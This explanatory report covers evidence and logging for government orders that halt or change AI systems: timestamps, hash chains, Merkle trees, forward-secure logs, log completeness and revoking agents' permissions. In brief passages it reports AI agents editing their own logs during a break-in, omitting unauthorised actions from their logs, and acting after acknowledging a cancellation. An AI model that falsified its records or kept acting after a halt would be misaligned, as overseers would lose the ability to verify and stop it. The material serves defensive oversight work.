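| Issue | The authority's signing system | 1 minute | Comparing the order with what officials knew by then |
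| Receipt | The delivery service | 1 second | Starting the deadline |
| Acknowledgement | The authority's system, when the reply arrives | 1 minute | Finding delays in staffing |
| Execution | The company's server | 50 milliseconds | Matching the command to entries on other servers |
| Effect | A customer or other outsider | 1 second | Ending the deadline, if it depends on effect |
| Verification | The inspector's device | 1 minute | Finding the inspector's trial requests in the company's log |
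| Release | The delivery service | 1 second | Fixing when people may use the system again |

Execution timestamps must be the most accurate because a command may pass through several servers in a second. Ordinary network synchronisation can usually keep clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, so the cost should be small.

A company under a deadline benefits if the record shows a late receipt and an early execution, and the authority may prefer the opposite, so a delivery service, which gains nothing either way, should record the time of receipt. Outsiders' clocks are more independent but often less accurate. In the pharmacy case, several hundred pharmacies recorded their own renewals, and some of their computers may have been minutes wrong. Errors that small would hardly matter there, since the last renewal went through 36 minutes after the one-hour limit. But California gives driverless-car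 companies two minutes to direct their vehicles out of an area, and with a limit that short, a clock error can change whether the record shows that a company complied.

### Testing a 120-second limit

Suppose an order gives a company 120 seconds after receiving it to send a command to the machines. The delivery service stamps receipt at 14:00:00.0, and the company's server stamps dispatch of the command at 14:01:59.6. The measured interval is 119.6 seconds, so the company seems to have complied with 0.4 seconds to spare.

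Each clock, however, is accurate only to within 0.3 seconds. If the delivery service's clock was 0.3 seconds fast and the company's was 0.3 seconds slow, the order actually arrived at 13:59:59.7 and the command left at 14:01:59.9. That interval is 120.2 seconds, which is a breach. With the opposite errors, it would be 119.0 seconds, which is within the limit, so the record cannot show whether the company complied.

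The same reasoning gives a general test. Let M be the measured interval, L the limit, and u₁ and u₂ the uncertainties of the two clocks. Each clock can make M too long or too short by at most its own uncertainty, so the true interval lies between M − u₁ − u₂ and M + u₁ + u₂.

- The record proves compliance if M + u₁ + u₂ ≤ L.
- The record proves a breach if M − u₁ − u₂ > L.

With these two clocks, the company can prove compliance only if the measured interval is at most 119.4 seconds, and the authority can prove a breach only if it is more than 120.6 seconds. If both clocks met the 50-millisecond standard of the US audit trail, the company could prove compliance with a measured interval of up to 119.9 seconds, so 119.6 would have been short enough. If the clocks were accurate only to within a second, it would need a measured interval of at most 118 seconds.

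#### One clock for both timestamps

The company could avoid most of this uncertainty by stamping receipt and dispatch with the same clock. Suppose the clock is fast by a constant amount c, the true time of receipt is r and the true time of dispatch is d. The timestamps are r + c and d + c, and their difference is d − r, the true interval. A measured interval of 119.6 seconds would then prove compliance even if the clock were an hour wrong.

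Subtracting two timestamps from the same clock cancels only a constant offset. Drift remains, but at ten parts in a million it adds only 1.2 milliseconds of error over two minutes. A clock correction can cause a larger error. If the synchronisation software sets the clock back by half a second between the two timestamps, the measured interval will be half a second too short. Computers also have a monotonic clock, a counter that only runs forward, and the log should include its reading at both moments.

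However, the one clock would belong to the company, which could stamp the receipt late, so the delivery service should still stamp it independently. If the two receipt times differ by more than the clocks' uncertainties and the normal transmission delay can explain, an inspector should ask why.

#### Who should bear the doubt

A company could fairly object that the test assumes the worst about both clocks, which is unlikely. If every error within 0.3 seconds is equally probable and the two clocks' errors are independent, the chance that the true interval exceeded 120 seconds is about 6%. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities might well accept that the company had complied.

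Those assumptions are doubtful, though, because a server clock that runs 0.3 seconds slow today will probably do so tomorrow, and the company may know it. Another advantage of the worst-case test is that two people with the same record will reach the same answer.

The law should probably treat the uncertain range differently for fines and for tests. An authority should have to prove a breach before it fines anyone, so 119.6 seconds would not lead to a penalty. But when a company is tested on whether it can meet the limit, the company should have to prove compliance, and it could avoid disputes by aiming for 110 seconds.

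### How a trusted timestamp works

A company's clock can be perfect and its records still dishonest, because staff can type any time they like into a document. A trusted timestamp is a signed statement by an independent service that a given document existed at a given time. Most services follow RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. In the pharmacy case, the regulator would use it like this:

1. The regulator's computer calculates a hash of the signed order, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document.
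2. It sends the hash to the timestamping service, usually with a random number so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. The order itself never leaves the regulator.
3. The service adds the time from its own clock and a serial number, and signs the result. This signed result is the timestamp token.
4. The regulator checks the signature, the hash and the random number, and stores the token with the order.
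5. Months later, an auditor calculates the hash of the stored order again. If it matches the hash in the token and the signature is valid, the order existed in exactly this form when the service signed.

The token may also include the accuracy of the service's clock. Under RFC 3161, as under the rule above, two tokens show which came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. A service can also promise that its own tokens will always be in the right order, however close together their times are.

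### The presumption in EU law

The EU gives special status to "qualified" timestamps. Article 42 of eIDAS, *Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps*, requires them to bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes to the data. They must also use an accurate time source linked to UTC and carry the signature or seal of a qualified provider, or something equivalent.

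Under Article 41 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), courts must presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the data attached to it is intact, much as they do for a qualified registered delivery. Other electronic timestamps don't get this presumption, but a court may not reject them merely because they are electronic or unqualified.

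In September 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* added rules on binding times to data and on the accuracy of the time source. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, the regulation concerns a separate presumption that a provider's service meets the requirements of Article 42.

A qualified timestamp is not necessarily very precise. ETSI EN 319 421, a European standard for timestamping services, calls for accuracy to within one second. That is enough to show that an order existed on Tuesday morning, but two services at that limit could not settle the 120-second case. Article 41 does not specify how a court should treat that one-second margin.

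### What a trusted timestamp cannot prove

Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy company writes on Thursday, "I withdrew the agent's access on Tuesday at 09:52," and has the sentence timestamped. The timestamp token proves that the sentence existed on Thursday, but it is no evidence that the engineer did anything on Tuesday. Even a token from 09:52 on Tuesday would prove only that the sentence existed by then, and the agent might have kept its access all week.

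A timestamp token shows only that a document existed by a certain date; the document could be years older. A company could also prepare one statement that it had complied and another that it could not comply, have both timestamped, and later show only the convenient one. Preventing this requires a record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, such as a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. The token also doesn't identify who requested it, so the author still has to sign the document.

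A company can narrow the range of times when a log entry could have been written by including the order's random code in the entry and having the entry timestamped within seconds. The entry must then have been written after the code was created and before the timestamp token was signed. This does not prove that the entry is true, but it leaves little time to invent a false one.

Trusted timestamps would be most useful for documents that an authority wants to keep secret for now, such as the risk evaluation that the Commerce Department later cited to justify its June order to Anthropic. If the department had timestamped that evaluation before sending the letter, it could have published the timestamp token immediately and kept the text sealed. A judge who later opened the document could use the token to confirm that it existed before 5:21pm on 12 June, but not that Lutnick had read it.

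## Making records hard to alter

A trusted timestamp protects one document, but an order's record has many entries, and someone could delete an entry together with its timestamp. In the pharmacy case, the last renewal went through at 10:40, and changing the log to 10:00 would have made it look as if the company had met a one-hour deadline. The regulator might write an order on Thursday and date it Tuesday to hide how slowly it reacted. An administrator at either organisation could delete an entry to cover up a mistake. An AI agent that can write to its own log could also change it, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face break-in.

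No software can stop people who control a computer from changing the files on it. Cryptography can make a record tamper-evident, meaning that a later check exposes the change, but only if someone else holds something to check the record against.

### Hash chains

A hash function produces the fingerprints that timestamping services sign. Calculating a fingerprint is easy, but finding two different files with the same fingerprint is infeasible. If the company changes 10:40 to 10:00, the entry's fingerprint changes completely. That doesn't help if the company stores the fingerprint next to the entry, because it can replace both.

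*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a digital version of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove an entry. A timestamping service gives each customer a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the document's fingerprint and information from the previous certificate. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones, an arrangement now known as a hash chain.

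The service cannot backdate a document, because the certificates from the earlier date are already in customers' hands and do not contain the document's fingerprint. It cannot postdate one either, because it does not yet know which requests will come just before the later date. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer to produce theirs, then the one after that. Haber and Stornetta admitted that a dishonest service could still deceive people by inventing a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would follow.

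In an AI company's log, each entry would contain the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changed an entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one recorded in the next. But no customers hold pieces of this chain, and a computer can recalculate a million fingerprints in seconds, so the company could change an entry and update every fingerprint after it. A chain that never leaves the company can therefore reveal changes by a careless intruder, but it is poor evidence that the company itself hasn't altered the log.

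Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain in a prototype that records AI agents' actions. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. When they created a second, conflicting version of the log, the chain never exposed it, because each version was internally consistent.

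### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to go through every link between that entry and a fingerprint the auditor already trusts. A Merkle tree shortens this check. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented it for digital signatures, and his paper *A Certified Digital Signature* (1979) calculated the resources it would need for about a million entries. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta later applied such trees to timestamps in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992).

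The tree combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one remains. This last fingerprint, the root, depends on every entry.

#### A tree of eight entries

Real fingerprints are often 64 characters long, so this example uses three-digit numbers and a toy rule for combining them. The rule is to multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add the results, and keep the last three digits. With a little arithmetic, anyone could find different numbers that give the same result, so real systems use a cryptographic hash function.

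| Entry | Fingerprint | Pairs | Fours | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulator signs the order | 412 | 845 | 560 | 906 |
| 2. Company receives it | 087 | | | |
| 3. Duty manager acknowledges it | 655 | 575 | | |
| 4. Engineer withdraws access, 09:52 | 230 | | | |
| 5. Last renewal goes through, 10:40 | 918 | 351 | 318 | |
| 6. Inspector finds no later renewal | 371 | | | |
| 7. Company passes 200 test renewals | 504 | 895 | | |
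| 8. Regulator lifts the order | 769 | | | |

Suppose the regulator has kept only the root, 906, and the company wants to prove that entry 5 is in the log. The company sends the entry and three fingerprints, 371, 895 and 560, and says whether each goes on the left or the right.

1. The regulator calculates the entry's fingerprint, 918, and combines it with 371. The sum is 3 × 918 + 7 × 371 = 5,351, which gives 351.
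2. It combines 351 with 895. The sum is 3 × 351 + 7 × 895 = 7,318, which gives 318.
3. It combines 560 with 318. The sum is 3 × 560 + 7 × 318 = 3,906, which gives 906, the root it kept.

The regulator has now confirmed entry 5 without seeing the other seven entries, which helps if they contain trade secrets or patients' details.

If the company changes 10:40 to 10:00, the entry's fingerprint becomes 143. With the same three fingerprints, the regulator now gets 026, then 343, then 081. The check fails because 081 is not 906. To pass the check with the false entry, the company would need other fingerprints that still lead to 906, which it could not feasibly find with a real hash function.

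An auditor who has a copy of the original tree can also find which entry changed. The left half still gives 560 but the right half no longer gives 318, so the change is in entries 5 to 8. Entries 7 and 8 still give 895, so the change is in entry 5 or 6. Entry 6 still has the fingerprint 371, so entry 5 changed.

#### Larger logs

Doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to the proof. For a log with n entries, the proof needs log₂ n fingerprints, rounded up, which is 3 for eight entries and 20 for 1,048,576. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compared a chain with a tree for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log could take 800 megabytes of data with the chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the tree.

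Crosby and Wallach's tree can also prove that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. In the pharmacy example, the root was 560 after the first four entries. An inspector who noted that number at 10:00 on Tuesday needs only one more fingerprint, 318, to confirm that the final root of 906 includes the same four entries. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper is completely untrustworthy, and stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs. A keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

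Chains are still the simplest way to show the exact sequence of events. Bayer and colleagues suggested that a company chain its own records and send a summary at intervals to a shared tree. The Agent Flight Recorder chains individual events, builds a tree for every 100 of them and links each tree's root to the previous one. With the trees added, the prototype exposed edits and deletions at all ten positions tested. A typical event took about 48 microseconds to record and 512 bytes to store, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Most of the test data was synthetic, but the time and storage needed are so small that they should rarely be a reason for an AI company to refuse to keep records this way.

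### Keys that change after every entry

Suppose an intruder takes over the pharmacy company's server at noon and wants to rewrite the morning's entries. If the server has authenticated its entries with the same secret key all day, the intruder can find the key and use it to authenticate forgeries. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a log that prevents this by changing its key after every entry:

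1. The server starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for each new entry.
3. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old one.

Anyone who has a key can calculate the next one but not the previous one. The intruder finds only the noon key, which cannot produce a valid code for an entry from 09:52. Cryptographers call a log with this property forward-secure. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recalculate every later key and check the whole log. In a message that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey wrote that at least two other people had apparently developed the idea independently.

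The method does not protect entries made after noon, because the intruder then controls what the server writes. It also cannot stop the intruder from deleting the morning's entries. The trusted machine will detect that they are missing but cannot restore them. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout or the write-once storage that securities brokers have used.

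If the company keeps a copy of the starting key, it can regenerate all the keys and rewrite the log of intervention orders. If only the regulator keeps a copy, the company can claim that the regulator forged the entries. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) criticised such shared-key logs because the public cannot verify them, but found that the alternatives based on public-key cryptography required a lot of computation.

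Schneier and Kelsey also noted that a server with a reliable connection can simply send each entry to another machine as it is written. Most servers that run AI models are always online, so changing keys would be more useful for robots and vehicles that lose their connection.

### Outside witnesses

A root protects the record only if the company sends it outside before anyone wants to change an entry. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root in newspaper advertisements, because libraries keep copies in many places. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and includes photographs of Haber with the current hash in the *New York Times*.

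An authority should publish the roots of its own order log too. If the health regulator published a root every evening, it could not backdate an order from Thursday to Tuesday, because the order would not match Tuesday's root.

A witness might be dishonest, however. Haber and Stornetta proposed a scheme in which the document's own fingerprint determines who must sign it, so that nobody can choose accomplices as witnesses. If a tenth of the possible witnesses were corrupt and the scheme required ten signatures, a forger would have to try about ten billion versions of the document before one selected only corrupt witnesses. Few regulators need anything this elaborate, but they do need more than one witness. Otherwise, a company could keep two versions of the log and give the root of one to the regulator and the root of the other to a court. Witnesses can expose this by comparing the roots they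 hold.

#### Whether to use a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and no single organisation controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it suits disputes between parties that have not agreed on a witness beforehand. Their recorder publishes each root on a blockchain, and in their tests only this step exposed the second version of the log. Assuming particular fees and a price for Ethereum's currency, they estimated that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

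Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on one, though they didn't test either. Most intervention orders would meet that condition, because the law that creates the power to halt can also name the witnesses, which might be two timestamping services and a national archive. A blockchain would be more useful in a dispute between a government and foreign customers who do not trust that government's institutions.

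A blockchain stores only the root, so if the company loses the log or refuses to hand it over, the root proves that a log existed but not what it contained. The company could also delay publishing a root until it had altered the entries, so somebody has to check that it publishes roots on schedule. If an agent performs one action a second and the company publishes a root after every 100 actions, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to change an entry before the root covering it is published.

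The hash function used to produce a published root may also become insecure while the root is still needed, because computers get faster and mathematicians find weaknesses. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew a timestamp before that happens by using a newer method to timestamp the document and its old certificate together. Haber and Stornetta had suggested renewing only the certificate, which fails if someone learns to make two documents with the same fingerprint.

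### What an intact record can leave out

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its contents, and it is complete if it contains everything it should. Chains, trees and published roots help to prove integrity, but a log can pass all these checks and still omit the most important event.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that fingerprints and signatures cannot by themselves show that a log is complete. They compare two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two authorised actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes an unauthorised action and does not log it. The two logs are identical, and so are their fingerprints and signatures. An auditor who sees nothing else cannot know which history is true, and so should not say that the agent obeyed the rules. The proof applies whenever an agent can act without leaving a trace in a record that its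 operator doesn't control.

An invented case in the same paper shows how another record can help. An agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails to outsiders, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The gateway's record proves that the log doesn't list every email from that account, but it doesn't show who sent the fourth.

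Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same weakness in real software. They added a hash chain to the records of the coding tool aider and made the tool write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the tool left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Omissions can also happen without dishonesty. Another coding tool, SWE-agent, sometimes rejects a model's reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such omissions in 19 of 28 runs of the unaltered tool with one model. They did so by comparing the tool's records with a separate log they had kept of the traffic between the tool and the model. In a further test, the same comparison exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks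 they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

In the pharmacy case, even an unaltered log with no renewals after 10:40 would be weak evidence that the halt worked, because the agent might have another route to the pharmacies that nobody logs.

Even if a log is complete, its operator can leave out records when answering a query. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of an operator that holds 20 matching receipts and returns only ten, each of which passes every cryptographic check. An inspector who wants every halt from June should download the whole log and search it, or query several independent logs that hold the same entries.

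#### Serial numbers from the authority

An authority can make one important kind of omission detectable by numbering its orders. Suppose the health regulator sends the pharmacy company four orders. Number 1 halts renewals, number 2 requires a warning to patients, number 3 requires a new dosing table, and number 4 lifts the halt. The company never warned anyone, so it deletes number 2 and rebuilds its chain. The chain passes its check, but the remaining orders are numbered 1, 3 and 4, so an auditor can see that one is missing.

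Numbering orders consecutively reveals a missing order only if the authority assigns the numbers, because the company could otherwise renumber the remaining orders. Each company also needs its own series. If the authority numbered all its orders in one national series, every company's record would have gaps where orders went to other companies, and a missing order would leave a gap that looked the same.

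Deleting the latest order leaves no gap in the numbering, so the authority should confirm the latest number to each company every month, even if it has issued nothing new. It should also list any numbers it has cancelled. The company's copies also prevent the authority from adding a backdated order if the numbers around that date are already taken.

The order's reference number should contain both this serial number and the random code that helps to date log entries. Officials should number oral orders and informal requests too, because neither the serial number nor the code would reveal a phone call they never numbered.

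### Storing an entry before acknowledging it

Records also disappear by accident. When a program saves something, the operating system may keep it in temporary memory before writing it to disk. If the pharmacy company's system acknowledges the order at 09:31 and loses power a moment later, the regulator will have an acknowledgement but the company may have no record of the order. The system should finish writing the order to disk before it replies.

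In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the overhead of making records hard to alter, using a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2. The prototype checks requests to an AI system against a policy, records each decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record had been safely stored when the system replied. Beshane built the prototype after the performance claimed for an earlier version could not be reproduced.

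| Method | Typical delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reply without waiting for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Reply once the record is on disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

These figures are for four processes running at once on one computer. Adding more processes did not raise the slower rate, because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order.

That difference would matter for a company whose agents take thousands of actions a second. But a company might receive an intervention order only once in several years, and nobody would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. The company should use the slower method for the order, its acknowledgement and the commands that carry it out, and could use the faster one for routine actions. The regulator should keep the receipt so that it can later demand the matching record. If a write fails, the prototype stops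 rather than leave a gap in the record. An order desk should also stop, and switch to the phone.

A safely stored record can still be false or incomplete. Beshane warns that the receipts do not prove the AI model ran as described. Without an outside witness, whoever controls the signing key could leave out recent records or keep two versions of the history.

Entries can also vanish when several programs write to the same log at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks AI agents' actions before they run. Its log was complete when actions came one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing then made each program wait its turn, write the entry in one operation and force it onto the disk. This eliminated the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as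 long.

The software that read Jing's log also skipped damaged lines without warning. Jing's remedy is a separate check that counts these lines. A shutdown may make hundreds of servers write to a log within seconds, so a company should test its log under that load. Otherwise it might lose entries during a shutdown, which a regulator is certain to ask about.

### Erasing personal data

A record that nobody can alter may conflict with people's right to have their data erased under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation makes exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. These exceptions may cover much of an order's record, but probably not every detail in the attached logs. In the pharmacy case, those logs might include patients' names and medicines, and deleting such an entry outright would break the chain.

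The usual solution is to keep only fingerprints in the chain or tree and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. When the company has to erase an entry, it destroys the encryption key. Nobody can then read the contents, but the fingerprint remains, so the chain still passes its check.

In the Agent Flight Recorder, the software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, which in turn comes from a master secret. Deleting only the event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. The company has to destroy the batch key and make sure that nobody can use the master secret to recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the company keeps data and on whether the remaining details still identify someone.

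The fingerprint can itself reveal personal data. A ten-digit patient number has only ten billion possible values, so a computer could hash all of them within an hour and see which one matches. The company should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it. If the company later destroys that value along with the key, nobody can test guesses against the fingerprint.

Crosby and Wallach's design lets the keeper of a log delete old entries under an agreed rule when their retention period ends, and prove that it deleted nothing else. A company could use this to delete routine renewals after two years while keeping every entry connected to an order.

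It is easier to leave most personal data out in the first place. The regulator can order the company to stop "all renewals of this drug" without naming any patients, and the pharmacies can keep the names in their own files. The names of the official who signed the order and the engineer who carried it out are also personal data, but the record exists partly to show who acted. The law that requires the record should specify how long those names stay in it.

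## Proving that software has stopped or changed

An entry such as "model halted, 18:40" can be genuine and unaltered but not show what stopped. A model with millions of users runs on many servers, other companies sell access to it, and agents that use it may have passed work to other software. A halt order should specify which of these must stop, and the record needs a separate time for each.

### Six states of a halt

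| State | Meaning | Best evidence | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests refused | The service rejects every new request for the model | Error messages in customers' logs | Answers already in progress |
| Running requests ended | No server is still producing an answer | An empty list of active requests from every server | Actions that agents have already started |
| Agents' tasks stopped | Every agent and subagent has ended or can no longer act | Records of the systems they act on, such as a bank's | Subagents missing from the company's list |
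| Credentials revoked | The access keys that agents use no longer work | Refusals logged by the systems that check the keys | Work those systems accepted earlier |
| Resellers' copies disabled | Every other company that offers the model has cut it off | Each reseller's own log | Copies at companies that nobody told |
| Weights locked or deleted | Nobody can load the model onto a server | An outside key-holder's log | Copies made earlier |

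A company may reach these states in any order, and the gaps between them can be long. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertised that it could work on coding tasks for long periods without intervention. If Anthropic had only refused new requests, tasks like these could have continued.

Few orders need all six states. If a model is giving the public dangerous answers, refusing new requests and ending the running ones may be enough. Deleting the weights is rarely wise. The Commerce Department lifted its June controls after 18 days. If Anthropic had deleted the weights, it could not have restored the model, and investigators could not have tested it.

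A company can lock a model's weights by encrypting them and giving part of the key to an outsider, such as a court or an auditor, whose help is then needed to decrypt them. The outsider's log shows whether anyone has asked to do so. METR had no such log to consult when OpenAI told it that the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was encrypted and off limits. Locking one copy leaves any backups unlocked, so the entry should list every place the company looked for them.

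### How one order became many in June 2026

The Commerce Department sent its letter only to Anthropic, but Anthropic could not carry out the order alone. According to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's outage notice, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models for "all users in all regions". AWS sold Fable 5 through two services. Bedrock had two entry points to the model and offered it in Virginia and Stockholm, while the other service covered four parts of the world. Anthropic also sold the model through Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

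Companies that had built products on Fable then had to act too. GitHub offered it in ten versions of its coding assistant Copilot, from a website to a phone app, and suspended it in all of them on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many models, suspended it for all users and wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return.

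Public notices give a rough sequence, here in UTC:

- 21:21 on 12 June: Anthropic received the letter.
- 00:50 on 13 June: Claude's status page announced that Anthropic had suspended both models, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).
- 01:26: AWS posted its notice.
- 03:04: The note-taking service Notion announced that it had disabled Fable, as Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records.
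- 08:25: Netlify, a web-hosting company, reported that requests to Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

IsDown does not state its time zone, but the time in its copy of the AWS notice, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), matches the UTC time given by Pingoru.

These are the times of the notices, and the cut-offs may have come earlier or later. If the 00:50 notice was accurate, Anthropic had suspended the models on its own services within three hours and 29 minutes of receiving the letter. It could therefore have met a 90-minute deadline or missed it by almost two hours. The AWS notice shows that Anthropic's request had arrived by 01:26, but not when AWS acted on it.

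Customers' error logs are better evidence. *Duo* (2026), an incident ticket from the software company GitLab, reports that users who selected Fable got errors until GitLab removed the model from its services. The cut-off must have happened between the last request that succeeded and the first that failed because of the suspension, and GitLab's servers could have logged both.

The word "resolved" in these notices does not reliably mean that the model is available again. Netlify marked its incident resolved on 15 June, while Fable was still suspended. Notion did so on 1 July, the day Anthropic restored the model. An auditor who relied on Netlify's entry would date the restoration 16 days too early.

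Notion also switched its customers' agents from Fable to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. That was consistent with an order about Fable. But if an authority had been worried about what the agents were doing, switching models would not have stopped it. A halt order should therefore state whether the company may substitute another model.

Each reseller needs its own entries for receipt, execution and effect, under the original order's number. AWS acted on a supplier's request, so without the order number its logs might record that it disabled a model but not that a government had ordered the shutdown.

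### Why cancelling a permission does not end the work

An agent acts on other companies' systems by presenting a credential. Revoking the credential does not stop requests that the agent has already sent but that have not yet been carried out.

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that a request can still use a permission after it has been withdrawn. One test used Kafka, software that passes messages between a company's systems. The test paused a request that had already passed its permission check, then deleted the permission. Every server in the group applied the deletion, but the request still wrote its data when it resumed. NATS, another messaging system, can report that no messages are stored or waiting while work it has already handed out can still publish results, so an empty queue is poor evidence that the work is over. Santos-Grueiro fixed the Kafka case with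 a gate that blocks new use of the withdrawn permission and reports success only after earlier requests have finished.

Toolkits for building agents have a similar weakness. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them and found a setup in each where an action took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. Cancellation could succeed or fail depending on whether a tool ran on a separate thread, which few inspectors would think to ask about.

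Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define what it would take for a task and all its descendants to be at rest, which they call quiescence. It means that the withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new. Establishing it takes four steps:

1. The company records that it has withdrawn the authority, and from then on nobody can issue new permissions under it.
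2. Every system on which the agents could act installs a block against the old authority and records when the block began.
3. Someone accounts for every subagent, credential, queued message and scheduled job. Each must have ended, be unable to act, or continue under a different valid authority. Anything a system accepted before its block began goes on a list.
4. Someone matches every message sent between systems with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Otherwise two systems could both truthfully report that they had nothing outstanding while a message was travelling between them.

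There are three possible verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate. If a system doesn't answer, the verdict is indeterminate, however long the company waits.

Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 cases. In the main cases, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then attempted the action anyway. When the controller only sent the cancellation, the action went through in both runs. It also went through when the controller withdrew the authority but the receiving system had no block. When the controller withdrew the authority and the receiving system had a block, the system refused the action in both runs, and did so again after a restart. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 falsified records whose fingerprints had been recalculated to match.

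All of this ran locally, without a real bank or cloud service. The method also needs a complete list of the systems the agents can reach, which may be the hardest thing for a real company to produce.

### A payment agent with three subagents

Suppose the banking supervisor in the invented payments case decides a limit is not enough and orders the company to halt the agent that pays a building firm's invoices. The agent has three subagents. Subagent 1 reads invoices, subagent 2 checks bank details on a supplier's servers, and subagent 3 has just queued an €8,400 payment at the bank for 15:00.

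| Time | Log entry | Whose log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:30:00 | The halt order arrives | Delivery service |
| 14:32:10 | The company withdraws the agent's authority | Company |
| 14:32:12 | The main agent and subagent 1 end | Company |
| 14:32:15 | The supplier acknowledges a request to cancel subagent 2 | Company |
| 14:33:05 | Subagent 3 ends and leaves one payment in the bank's queue | Company |
| 14:34:30 | Subagent 2 stops working for the building firm but continues for another customer, under that customer's permission | Supplier |
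| 14:36:20 | The bank begins to refuse payments under the withdrawn authority | Bank |
| 15:00:00 | The bank refuses the queued payment | Bank |
| 15:10:00 | The inspector compares the logs and finds nothing unaccounted for | Inspector |

By 14:33:05, every program on the company's own servers had ended, but the correct verdict was still "not quiescent" because the payment was waiting. The halt took effect at 14:36:20. If the bank had installed its block at 15:01, the money would have left 27 minutes after the company's last program ended. If the bank had not replied, the verdict would have been "indeterminate".

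*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running agents in which the audit record would include the time of the withdrawal, the delay before it reached other systems, the actions already completed and the remaining exposure. In this case, the delay was 250 seconds, and the exposure was €8,400 until the bank's block began. Under the design, people would also treat the case as an incident if the delay exceeded a limit declared beforehand.

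Subagent 2 complicates the shutdown. Switching off everything below the main agent would also have stopped the other customer's work, while switching off only what the company itself ran would have missed subagent 2. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes both errors and proposes a rule that stops exactly the agents with no valid authority left. The rule makes sense if the problem is the building firm's permission. But if subagent 2 is itself faulty, it should stop for everyone, and the order has to specify that.

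The company may also be unable to make the supplier comply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that when organisations' agents share an environment, each organisation loses the power to control the whole. A company should therefore agree with its suppliers in advance that they will pass on halt orders and return their logs.

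### Orders to change a system

A change order leaves the system running, so the record has to show that the new version differs from the old one in the way the order required. A fingerprint of the weights identifies a version much more precisely than the model's name, which can stay the same. Fable 5, for example, returned in July under the same name.

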